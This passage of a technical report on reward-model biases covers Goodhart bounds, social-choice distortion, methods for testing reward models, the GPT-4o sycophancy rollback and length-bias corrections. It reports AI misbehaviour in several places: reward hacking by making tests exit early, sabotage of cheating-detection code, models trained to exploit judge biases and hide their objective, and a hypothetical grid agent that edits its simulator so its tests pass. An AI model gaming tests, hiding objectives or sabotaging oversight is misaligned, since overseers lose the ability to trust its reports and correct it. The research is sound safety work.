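Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the KL penalty eventually leads to ever higher true reward. It is reasonable to assume light tails for many judges, but not independence, because a systematic bias depends on features that also affect quality. For example, a judge biased towards length gives a padded answer a higher score, even though the padding makes the answer worse.

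Another approach is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward function corresponds to a direction, and training moves the policy in the direction that raises the measured reward fastest. The true reward rises too, as long as its direction is less than 90° from that movement. Eventually the policy reaches an edge of the possible policies, because no action can have a probability above 100%, and has to turn and follow it. After the turn, the true reward may fall while the measured reward keeps rising.

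This leads to a rule for early stopping. If a developer knows that the two rewards are at most θ degrees apart, training cannot lower the true reward while its direction stays within 90° − θ of the measured reward. If θ is 30°, for example, the limit is 60°. Stopping at this limit often gives up gains that further training would have brought. The rule also needs a finite, fully known environment and a reliable value for θ, neither of which a developer has when training a language model.

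In *Correlated Proxies*, from 2025, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan start from something that developers can at least estimate, the correlation between score and true reward on the reference policy's own outputs. Call it ρ, and measure both in standard deviations. The score is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with it. Optimisation can raise the average error by at most √χ², where χ² is the average, over the reference policy's outputs, of (π/π_ref − 1)². It follows that

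gain in true reward ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

If ρ is 0.6 and χ² is 1, the score can rise by at most 1 standard deviation, which would guarantee a true gain of at least 0.33. A rise of 0.7 guarantees only that any true loss is at most 0.17. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ² instead of the KL divergence.

In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 has a χ² of about a million, because χ² grows with the billionfold rise in probability itself, while the KL divergence grows with its logarithm. But a χ² penalty also discourages good outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. The correlation also has to hold for the true reward, which developers can estimate only through labels that may share the judge's bias.

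### Distortion in social choice

In this report, "distortion" means an error in a judge's scores. The word has a different meaning in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang define it as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility a training method achieves, so a value of 1 is perfect. This kind of distortion can be high even when every rater reports honestly and the reward model fits the pooled data exactly.

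Suppose 80% of users get 0.1 units of utility from answer A and none from B, while the other 20% get 1 unit from B and none from A. Average utility is 0.08 for A and 0.20 for B. Each user chooses between the answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by 6. The majority picks A 65% of the time and the minority almost never does, so A wins about 52% of all comparisons. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices therefore scores A higher than B, although B gives users 2.5 times as much utility on average. Comparisons record which answer people prefer, and fitting the formula to both groups' choices together can't recover how strongly each group feels.

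Gölz and colleagues prove that when the multiplier (6 in the example) is large, no method can guarantee a distortion below about half the multiplier. One method reaches that limit by looking for a policy whose answers no other policy's can beat in pairwise comparisons. RLHF and DPO have at least twice that distortion in the worst case. With a KL penalty, their distortion can grow exponentially with the multiplier or have no limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs for comparison. These results concern disagreement among users, and would hold even if researchers removed every bias for length or flattery.

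### From a small bias to a catastrophe

Some researchers expect errors in rewards to become dangerous as AI systems grow more capable. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider an agent that maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes, and call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between two baselines. The higher baseline is the value of acting without any knowledge of the world or of people's wishes, like a robot with random controls, which falls over and does little harm. The lower baseline is the value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal, like a highly capable robot that would rearrange the world to suit a random goal.

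One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward penalises outages and favours code that passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The measured reward improves until a serious blackout occurs. A less capable agent would have failed to get either change accepted.

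The theorem states how much information about people's wishes a reward must contain to avoid catastrophe:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V ‖ v)

Here p is the highest chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. V is the safety threshold, v is close to the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal, and both enter the KL term as probabilities. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the requirement is 2.3 million bits. Each recorded comparison supplies at most one bit, so a developer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons.

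That is a lot of data but not an impossible amount. Marklund and colleagues reach astronomical figures by supposing that specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes, and that a reward would have to cover millions or billions of them. They also assume that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. In an extension, they group outcomes that have the same value and argue that the requirement stays very large. But the groups are still independent of one another, whereas people and language models generalise widely from a few examples of harm.

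Their theorem also has little bearing on slight biases, because it is about rewards that are uninformative over most of the space of outcomes. A judge whose scores are within 0.2 points of the true reward on every outcome contains a great deal of information about people's wishes, so the theorem doesn't predict that optimising its scores leads to disaster. Marklund and colleagues note that most known cases of agents exploiting rewards were harmless and that developers could usually fix the reward. They also prove that, for any amount of information, some combination of a reward and a limit on optimisation does better than acting without knowledge.

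Generalisation is another route to catastrophe. An agent that learns to exploit one flaw might become more willing to exploit others, or to misbehave in ways that no judge rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to make the program exit with a success signal before the tests had run.

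When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other settings. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about harmful goals. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but some of the misbehaviour remained in agent tasks.

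The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, even though the model still cheated. The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on whether the model treats the cheating as wrong. A policy that writes long answers because a judge scores them higher has no obvious reason to treat this as cheating, but the experiment did not test habits of this kind.

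In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a public model, Llama 3.3 70B, to repeat earlier work at Anthropic by Marks and colleagues. They first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then used DPO to reward answers that exploited the biases. They left five biases out of this second stage, but the model began to exploit those more often too.

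That is evidence that a model can learn a general habit of doing whatever a judge likes. But the model had read about the five biases in the documents, so it only had to apply facts it had already learned. Sheshadri and colleagues also built the behaviour deliberately by rewarding many biases at once. When they trained the model only to imitate answers that exploited biases, it extended the behaviour to the five biases less well. An ordinary policy learns from scores without a list of the judge's weaknesses, and we don't know whether it would form the same general habit.

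Outside the laboratory, agents can also seek information about how they are scored. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on a real intrusion by OpenAI agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. It found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Harm from agents' attention to scoring is therefore more than a theoretical concern, but the report does not trace the intrusion to a slight bias in a reward model.

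Critics of the argument can point out that a model's common habits are easy to notice. ChatGPT's users noticed its overfamiliar tone, and OpenAI could then search for the words involved. When the policy that Cheng and colleagues trained began to answer mathematics problems with "Happy Birthday.", the fault was obvious without a special audit. Developers can stop the run, change the reward and train again.

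This reply works for habits that people recognise and whose early effects can be reversed. The loan model described earlier conveyed applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries, each of which looked normal when read alone. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained their model to hide its objective, after which it almost never admitted it under automated questioning. However, anyone could still see the needless decimals and film recommendations, so the training hid only the reason for them. Being able to see a behaviour helps least when its first occurrence does the damage, as in the electricity grid example.

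Many biases also have a ceiling. Once every answer contains a compliment, the policy can't gain more by making compliments more common, and the loss is at most δ. This limit assumes that the error is small even for disastrous outcomes, which is the weak point of the argument. Suppose raters reject an outcome 99.9% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula puts it 6.9 points below the alternative, whether the outcome is a lost document or a city without power. Such comparisons give almost no information about how much worse a disaster is than an ordinary failure. If scores accumulate over steps, 350 bonuses of 0.02 points would outweigh the 6.9-point difference. An agent would need a situation in which causing the disaster let it collect those bonuses, for example by removing a limit on how long it may run. None of the experiments described here produced such a situation.

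The best evidence for dangerous generalisation starts from large scoring errors, not small biases. For example, a program that reports success without running the tests earns full marks for no work, so the error is as large as the whole reward from the start. Stronger optimisation can make an agent more likely to find such a flaw, but the flaw doesn't grow out of a small bias. A reward model may have a flaw of that size whether or not it has a measurable bias, such as a slight preference for long answers. The presence or absence of small biases is therefore weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, and a developer who wants to know that risk has to look for large errors directly.

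## What different ways of testing a reward model reveal

A developer can test a reward model by scoring a fixed collection of outputs whose quality people have already judged. This test is quick and works the same way for every new version of the model. But a small bias becomes common only when a policy optimises for the scores, which this test doesn't involve. To test the effect of optimisation, the developer can pick the highest-scoring of several outputs, or train a policy on the reward model's scores and examine what it learns. Both methods take more work, and their results apply mainly to the policy used.

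### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

The format of a test affects how much bias it shows. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, asked four open-weight language models to judge answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational prompts. They recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, had another language model rewrite the losing answer, and asked the judge again. The rewrite made the answer more assertive, more elaborate or more deferential, without changing its facts or correcting any mistakes. The table shows how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer, averaged over the three styles.

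| Judge | Scoring each answer alone | Choosing between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Pairwise judging was about four times as easy to sway, and larger judges were no harder to sway than small ones. Style may not have caused all of the switches. Only the losing answer changed, so any new verdict counted as a switch towards it. A neutral paraphrase would probably also have reversed some close verdicts, but Tripathi and colleagues do not report a neutral rewrite for comparison.

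In their second experiment, they wrote prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as a number of paragraphs or a list of keywords, and used a program to confirm that both answers followed all three. The judges had to assess only the formatting, so the correct verdict was always a tie. When the judges scored the two answers separately, they gave them equal marks between 85% and 93% of the time. When they compared the answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option.

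A pointwise judge's bias can matter even when few of its verdicts switch. Suppose a judge rounds its scores to whole marks, and the quality of the answers is spread evenly between one mark and the next. A bias that adds 0.1 before rounding will raise the mark by a full point one time in ten and otherwise leave it unchanged. The average increase is still 0.1, and training responds to it over thousands of outputs.

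A judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common one for that pair. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so most of the instability came from a minority of the 29 questions. On one question, 56% of the verdicts differed, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. Yagubyan paired answers of similar quality, so the average is probably higher than it would be for ordinary pairs. The order of the answers was also shuffled between runs, so some of the variation may reflect a preference for one position.

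Repeated runs reduce this noise but not a consistent bias. The majority verdict of 11 runs matched that of all 50 about 95% of the time. Using a second prompt with the same meaning but different wording changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

There is also a good case for pairwise judging. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how well each format agreed with human verdicts on two sets of answers. The first contained ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The second was LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer looks impressive but fails to do what the user asked. The table shows the results.

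| Judge | Ordinary pairs, pointwise | Ordinary pairs, pairwise | Misleading pairs, pointwise | Misleading pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

On ordinary pairs, all four judges did better when they compared the two answers directly than when they scored each answer separately, but on misleading pairs they did worse. Showing a judge both answers makes real differences in quality easier to detect, but it also makes superficial differences more prominent. Part of the advantage on ordinary pairs may come from the scoring scale, because answers scored in whole marks often tie even when a person preferred one of them. The disadvantage on misleading pairs shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points for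 GPT-4o, and it may be smaller still for current models.

Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose. So they had the judge assess each answer separately before comparing the two. For GPT-4o mini, this raised agreement on misleading pairs from 68.0% to 78.1% but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67.2% to 64.1%.

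Pairwise verdicts can also contradict one another. In a test by Tripathi and colleagues, Llama 3 judges preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C, in 8% to 11% of cases. Scoring each answer separately can't produce such a cycle. Direct comparison is the more sensitive way to find biases, because even a faint preference shows up in the verdict, but this sensitivity also makes it easier to exploit. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a pairwise ranking, while a ranking based on separate scores changed much less.

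### Accuracy on fixed pairs

Most published results for reward models are benchmark accuracies. In RewardBench, the reward model scores a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt, and the result is the share of pairs in which the preferred one scores higher. RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues released in 2025, mostly compares one acceptable answer with three unacceptable ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

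Accuracy is a reasonable measure of a reward model's skill, but a small bias hardly affects it. Suppose a reward model gets 85% of a benchmark's 2,000 pairs right. In 5% of the pairs, only the worse answer has some irrelevant feature, and the model's bonus for that feature turns a tenth of those verdicts from right to wrong. Accuracy drops by half a percentage point, which nobody would notice because the standard error is 0.8 points. If the better answer has the feature equally often, the bonus also corrects some wrong verdicts, and the drop may disappear.

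Some benchmarks control for style. RM-Bench, from 2024, gives each prompt a right and a wrong answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Of the nine possible comparisons per prompt, three pair answers in the same style, three pair a plainer right answer with a more elaborate wrong one, and three do the reverse.

This design is useful because it reports accuracy separately for each group, which helps distinguish a biased reward model from one with little skill. For example, a reward model might score the right answer 0.3 points higher for its content but add 0.5 points for each step towards the more elaborate style. It would get every comparison right except the three in which the right answer is plainer, for an overall accuracy of 67%. A reward model with no bias but little skill could also score 67% overall, but its accuracy would be the same in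 every group.

Leading reward models from 2024 averaged 46.6% accuracy on RM-Bench when style worked against the right answer, which is worse than guessing. Fein and colleagues made correct answers wordier and found that several newer models have the opposite fault. A breakdown by style would show that fault too, but it wouldn't show the effect of features the designers didn't vary, or how often a trained policy would use the styles they did vary.

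### Changing one feature at a time

A researcher can measure a bias in points by changing a single feature of an answer and comparing the two scores. The average difference over many answers is the bonus δ in the odds formula for KL-penalised training. It is hard to know which features to change. People have suggested length, flattery and bold text, but a reward model may reward something nobody has thought of.

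In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the search for biases and applied it to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that doubled answer length in Li and colleagues' experiment. The model had the top score on RewardBench 2 at the time.

The search starts from prompts on a single topic, such as debugging Python code or opinions on politicians. Several language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and suggests features that the high-scoring answers share. It isn't told that the aim is to find biases, so that it won't just list well-known ones. For each suggested feature, another model edits answers to add or remove it, changing as little else as possible.

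A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score while Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a substitute for human judgement, prefers the version without it more often than not. The most promising features go back to a language model, which proposes variations, and the process repeats. The remaining features are then tested on new prompts, with edits by three models from different companies, which makes it less likely that one editor's habits explain the result.

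One lineage in the search shows why the variations matter. The average change in the reward model's score is shown next to the share of comparisons in which Claude preferred the edited answer.

| Feature | Change in score | Claude prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

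The search began with a typing error in a single answer. The reward model penalised typing errors, so a researcher who tested only that idea would have found no bias and stopped. Two variations later, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces. It also did this on many, but not all, other conversational topics.

The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate features for a final test on unseen prompts. Ten passed, meaning that the reward model scored answers with the feature higher and Claude preferred answers without it, both with statistical significance. One candidate was an unsourced quotation attributed to a named official in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias behind it, so they tested invented details in general. Invented details raised the reward model's score by 2.5 points on average,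 but Claude preferred the answers that contained them only 16% of the time.

How much a bias matters depends on both the size of the bonus and how often the policy already shows the feature. Suppose β is 0.5. If 5% of a policy's answers about fictitious events contain invented details, a bonus of 2.5 points raises the share to 89%. If one answer in a million has triple spaces, a bonus of 0.41 points raises that to only about two in a million. The bias towards triple spaces is more surprising, but a policy would be much less likely to learn it.

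The same edits show that biases vary by topic. On a broad mixture of prompts, the Skywork model favoured only bold text out of the seven formatting features tested. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists, which an audit on general prompts would have missed.

Testing a reward model by editing answers also has limits. Adding a feature can change something else in the answer, and the method can't find a bias that Claude shares, since Claude decides what counts as undesirable. It also doesn't show which features a policy would produce after training, because the first suggested features come from the answers of ordinary language models.

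### Faults placed in an agent's work

Researchers can edit the record of an agent's task in a similar way. Plan-RewardBench compares whole trajectories that may differ in many respects, whereas *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) changes one step at a time. It uses a simulated customer-support desk with tools for looking up orders, checking eligibility and issuing refunds. A fixed script handles every case correctly. A program then introduces a single fault, such as issuing a refund without the eligibility check, and reruns the altered sequence so that the tools' responses stay realistic.

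Each faulty run has a known fault and a clean original. The set contains 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Four of the six kinds leave the agent's final reply unchanged. For example, when the agent refunds the right amount, the customer gets the same message whether or not the agent checked eligibility.

A judge that reads only the customer's request and the final reply can't detect those four kinds of fault. Yet one such judge, based on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, flagged between 34% and 76% of them. It gave the clean originals the same verdicts because it had received the same text, so its recall, the share of faults it flagged, doesn't show that it could detect them. It flagged between 0% and 76% of clean runs, depending on the kind of case.

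Mohammadi therefore scores each judge by the rate at which it flags the faulty versions minus the rate at which it flags the clean originals. A judge that always flags the faulty version and never the original gets +1, and one that can't tell the two apart gets 0.

| Judge | Flags faulty runs | Flags clean runs | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, reads only the reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
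| Qwen2.5 14B, checks each step | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, checks each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Program with eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% | +0.60 |

Llama 3.1 has the highest recall of the judges, but it flagged nearly everything, including all the clean runs. The first row shows why each faulty case should be compared with its own original. Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from recall gives 0.28, while the paired comparison gives 0.16. Much of the 0.28 arises because the faults occurred more often in cases the judge was likely to flag even without a fault.

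When the same Qwen model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged. The instructions also mattered, not just access to the steps, because its paired difference on these faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69 when it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply.

The judge was much worse at checking the reply itself. One category of fault was a promise by the agent that nothing in the record supported. There were four such sentences, and the judge caught one of them every time but the other three only once in 42 runs. A policy could therefore learn to make those three promises freely, and the 18% recall for the whole category would not show this.

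The judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's real work were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct. The faults in this test are also artificial and all come from one kind of work. Real agents may make mistakes that are easier or harder to see, and they may make several at once.

The paired test shows insensitivity to safety checks more than a preference for skipping them. If a judge gives a run the same score with and without a safety check, training doesn't reward the agent for keeping the check. Any small bonus for finishing in fewer steps would then be enough to teach the agent to skip it.

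### Selecting and training with the reward model

Best-of-N selection tests a reward model on the policy's own outputs and puts some optimisation pressure on the scores. The developer needs a separate measure of the selected answers' quality, but can reuse the same sampled answers for many reward models and for every smaller N. If the selected answers grow longer or more flattering as N rises, the reward model favours something correlated with length or flattery in that policy's outputs.

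But best-of-16 optimises only lightly, with a KL divergence of 1.8 from the reference policy. Matching the divergence of 19.0 in Stiennon and colleagues' most strongly optimised run would require about 485 million draws per prompt. Best-of-N also can't reveal behaviour that never appears in the reference policy's draws, whereas training can gradually make such behaviour common.

Benchmark accuracy predicts the results of light selection, such as best-of-N sampling, better than the results of training. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 closely tracked best-of-N performance. For PPO training, a reasonable score was necessary for good results but not sufficient. Policies improved much less when the reward model descended from a different base model than the policy did, even if the reward model had a high score, possibly because it had been trained on few outputs like the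 policy's.

Older studies had already found that scores on the original RewardBench were weakly related to how well the trained policies performed. In a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy. Those reward models are now out of date, and recent ones score close to the maximum on the benchmark, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest.

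Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why even perfect accuracy may not be enough. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but training depends on how much higher. Suppose a policy writes good answers with probability p and mediocre ones otherwise, and the reward model scores the good ones g points higher. Basic policy-gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises its average score fastest, then changes the log-odds of a good answer at a rate of

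p · (1 − p) · g

When p is 50%, the rate is 0.25 if g is 1 and 0.0025 if g is 0.01. The reward model ranks every pair correctly in both cases, but the policy learns a hundred times more slowly in the second.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the reward model's scores on the policy's own outputs, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time rises tenfold. In their experiments, a policy trained with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores had very low variance improved more slowly than policies trained with less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out.

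The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives terrible answers −10, adequate ones 1.00 and excellent ones 1.01. A policy that often writes terrible answers gets a strong signal to stop, but one that already writes only adequate and excellent answers gets almost no signal to improve. The same reward model can therefore train one policy well and another poorly, and no single accuracy figure can show this difference.

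This also affects how biases grow. For the second policy, a length bonus of 0.02 would be twice the gap between an adequate answer and an excellent one, so training would reward extra length more than excellence. On a benchmark of terrible and adequate answers, the bonus would never change a verdict. Some algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt, which restores the signal when variance is low but enlarges the length bonus by the same factor.

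After a full training run, the developer can examine the resulting policy instead of having to predict any of this. But a full run takes far more compute, and it tests only one policy, one set of prompts and one value of β. The developer also has to examine the policy in the settings where people will use it. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, the model's ordinary chats looked fine after safety training, but it continued to misbehave in agent tasks.

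### Why fixed outputs cannot certify a correction

Suppose a developer finds that a reward model favours length, so they subtract a penalty from the score for every extra word. The scores no longer depend on length on the audit distribution. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that, in general, no measurement on that fixed set of outputs can confirm that the correction helped.

One test compares the policy optimised against the corrected reward model with the policy optimised against the original one. The policies can differ in their true reward and in the average level of irrelevant features that the correction didn't target, such as a confident tone. If the true reward rises and these features stay the same, the correction succeeded. If the true reward rises but one of these features changes, the correction succeeded with a side effect. If one of these features changes and the true reward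 doesn't rise, the correction replaced one bias with another. If the true reward falls and these features stay the same, the reward model was overcorrected.

The proof uses one example of each. Every output has three numbers, for length, confidence and accuracy, and each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The true reward is accuracy alone. The original reward model adds up all three numbers, and the corrected one leaves out length.

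In this setting, if the score gives length a weight of 1, exponential reweighting raises average length by 1/β. It raises the average of each other feature by 1/β times that feature's correlation with length among the reference policy's outputs. If the policy's longer answers tend to be more accurate, rewarding length also raises accuracy. Removing the reward for length reverses these changes. With β at 1, each of four reference policies gives a different result.

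| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | One bias replaces another |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence, while this table uses −0.5, so confidence falls in the proof but rises in the table. The definition counts a change in either direction as substitution, even though a fall in an irrelevant feature would often be welcome.

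Now suppose the developer audits both reward models on outputs in which the three features are uncorrelated. The audit outputs, their true rewards and both models' scores are the same in all four cases, so any statistic the developer calculates from them is also the same, whether it is accuracy, a style-controlled win rate or the correlation between score and length. The theorem covers RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Larger or better-labelled test sets don't help, because the missing information is how the features are correlated in the policy's own outputs.

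The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how often they occur. Its proof also assumes that the audit outputs differ from those of the reference policy. A developer who audits the reference policy's own outputs and knows β can use the reweighting formula to estimate what each optimised policy would do. The estimate fails when optimisation favours outputs that the sample doesn't contain. If a behaviour appears once in 100,000 outputs, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it.

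Tests that use only rankings also miss changes in the size of the scores. If a correction also halves every score, the halving doesn't change the ranking, but it has the same effect on training as doubling β. The policy then moves less from the reference policy, and a developer might credit the correction with an improvement that weaker optimisation alone would have produced. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore recommends reporting the size of the scores before and after a correction.

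The second theorem shows that a developer who also has the outputs of both optimised policies, and measures their true reward and every irrelevant feature on a list, can always tell which of the four results occurred. This follows directly from the definitions of the four results, which use exactly those quantities.

The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet because the developer needs a measure of true reward, a complete list of irrelevant features, and policies that have reached the optimum. Passing the test shows only that no feature on the list changed. Because the theorem compares averages, the test would also miss a correction that made half the answers more confident and the other half less so.

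The paper recommends running best-of-N or a short training run with the corrected reward model, on at least two reference policies of different lineages. The developer should track at least length, confidence and sycophancy. In an experiment described in the next section, a length penalty made answers shorter as intended but also made the policy overconfident. Public rankings such as Chatbot Arena use the outputs of trained policies, but they report overall preference, which would not reveal such a change.

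### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows what can happen when a test uses the right outputs but measures the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and described the case in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (both 2025).

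The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy too. OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

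Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concern was mainly its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured it.

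OpenAI therefore had to choose between good metrics and the impressions of a few testers. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test examined the outputs of the trained policy, as the second theorem requires, but it measured whether users liked the answers. If the training had taught the model to please users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, that fault would have raised the measure. A separate count of how often the model agreed with mistaken users would have been more informative, as would ratings from people with no stake in the conversation.

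After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add evaluations of sycophancy to its release process, and that behavioural problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer to try models before release.

These changes address a known bias and make it easier to act on vague warnings, but they don't ensure that the list will include the next habit. It didn't include GPT-5.1's habit of mentioning goblins, which appeared later the same year.

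### The tests side by side

The costs below are relative, since they depend on the size of the models and on how the developer measures quality.

| Test | What it reveals | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise and pointwise verdicts on the same answers | Whether the format makes a judge easier to sway | The size of a bonus, and biases that appear in both formats | Low: a few judgements per pair, more if repeated to reduce noise |
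| Accuracy on fixed pairs | General skill at recognising better answers | Small biases, and the effects of training | Low once people have labelled the pairs |
| Style-controlled pairs | How far known styles reverse verdicts | Styles that the designers did not vary | Low to moderate: several versions of each answer |
| Edits to one feature | The bonus for that feature, in points | Features that nobody edits, and how often a policy would show them | Moderate: rewriting and checks on the edits |
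| Automatic search | Biases that nobody had suspected | Biases shared with the model that decides what is undesirable | Moderate to high: many rounds of rewriting and scoring |
| Faults placed in trajectories, paired with clean runs | Which faults a judge detects, apart from its general suspicion | Faults unlike the artificial ones | Moderate: a simulated environment, then cheap labels |
| Best-of-N | What light optimisation selects from a particular policy | Behaviour too rare to appear among the draws | Moderate: N outputs per prompt and a separate measure of quality |
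| Full training, with several features tracked | What a particular policy learns from the scores | Features off the list, and results for other policies | High: a training run and a broad evaluation |

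## What happens when a known bias is corrected

A developer who finds a bias can adjust the judge's scores, change the objective the policy trains on, or change the judge itself. Each approach has reduced the bias it targeted in at least some experiments. But the targeted feature usually appears alongside others in the policy's outputs, so correcting the bias changes those too, sometimes for the worse.

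### Length penalties and calibration

The simplest correction for length bias subtracts a fixed number of points per token. If a reward model adds 2 points for every 100 extra tokens, a penalty at the same rate cancels the bias exactly. Real reward models rarely have such a constant bonus. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that scores stop rising with length beyond roughly 100 tokens, so a penalty that suits short answers is too large for long ones.

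Penalties can still work well. When Li and colleagues scaled down each answer's score according to its length, their larger model kept its benchmark gains without writing longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews other, less favourable results. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to DPO and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. With β at 0.05, the policy's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries fell from about 56% to about 45%. Changes at other values of β were small enough to be due to chance. Miao and colleagues (2025) retested a fixed length penalty in PPO with three language models. Quality still declined late in training, and the policies refused too many requests. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often penalised and unpenalised policies refused.

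Huang and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the length bonus from the scores. They score a large set of answers, fit a smooth curve of score against length, and subtract the curve. This calibration needs no new labels, but it assumes that true reward doesn't depend on length, so it also removes any credit that longer answers deserve. It raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 2.9 points across 33 reward models. Policies trained by DPO on the calibrated scores also had length-adjusted win rates 7 to 9.5 points higher than those trained on the original scores.

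### Removing a direction inside the reward model

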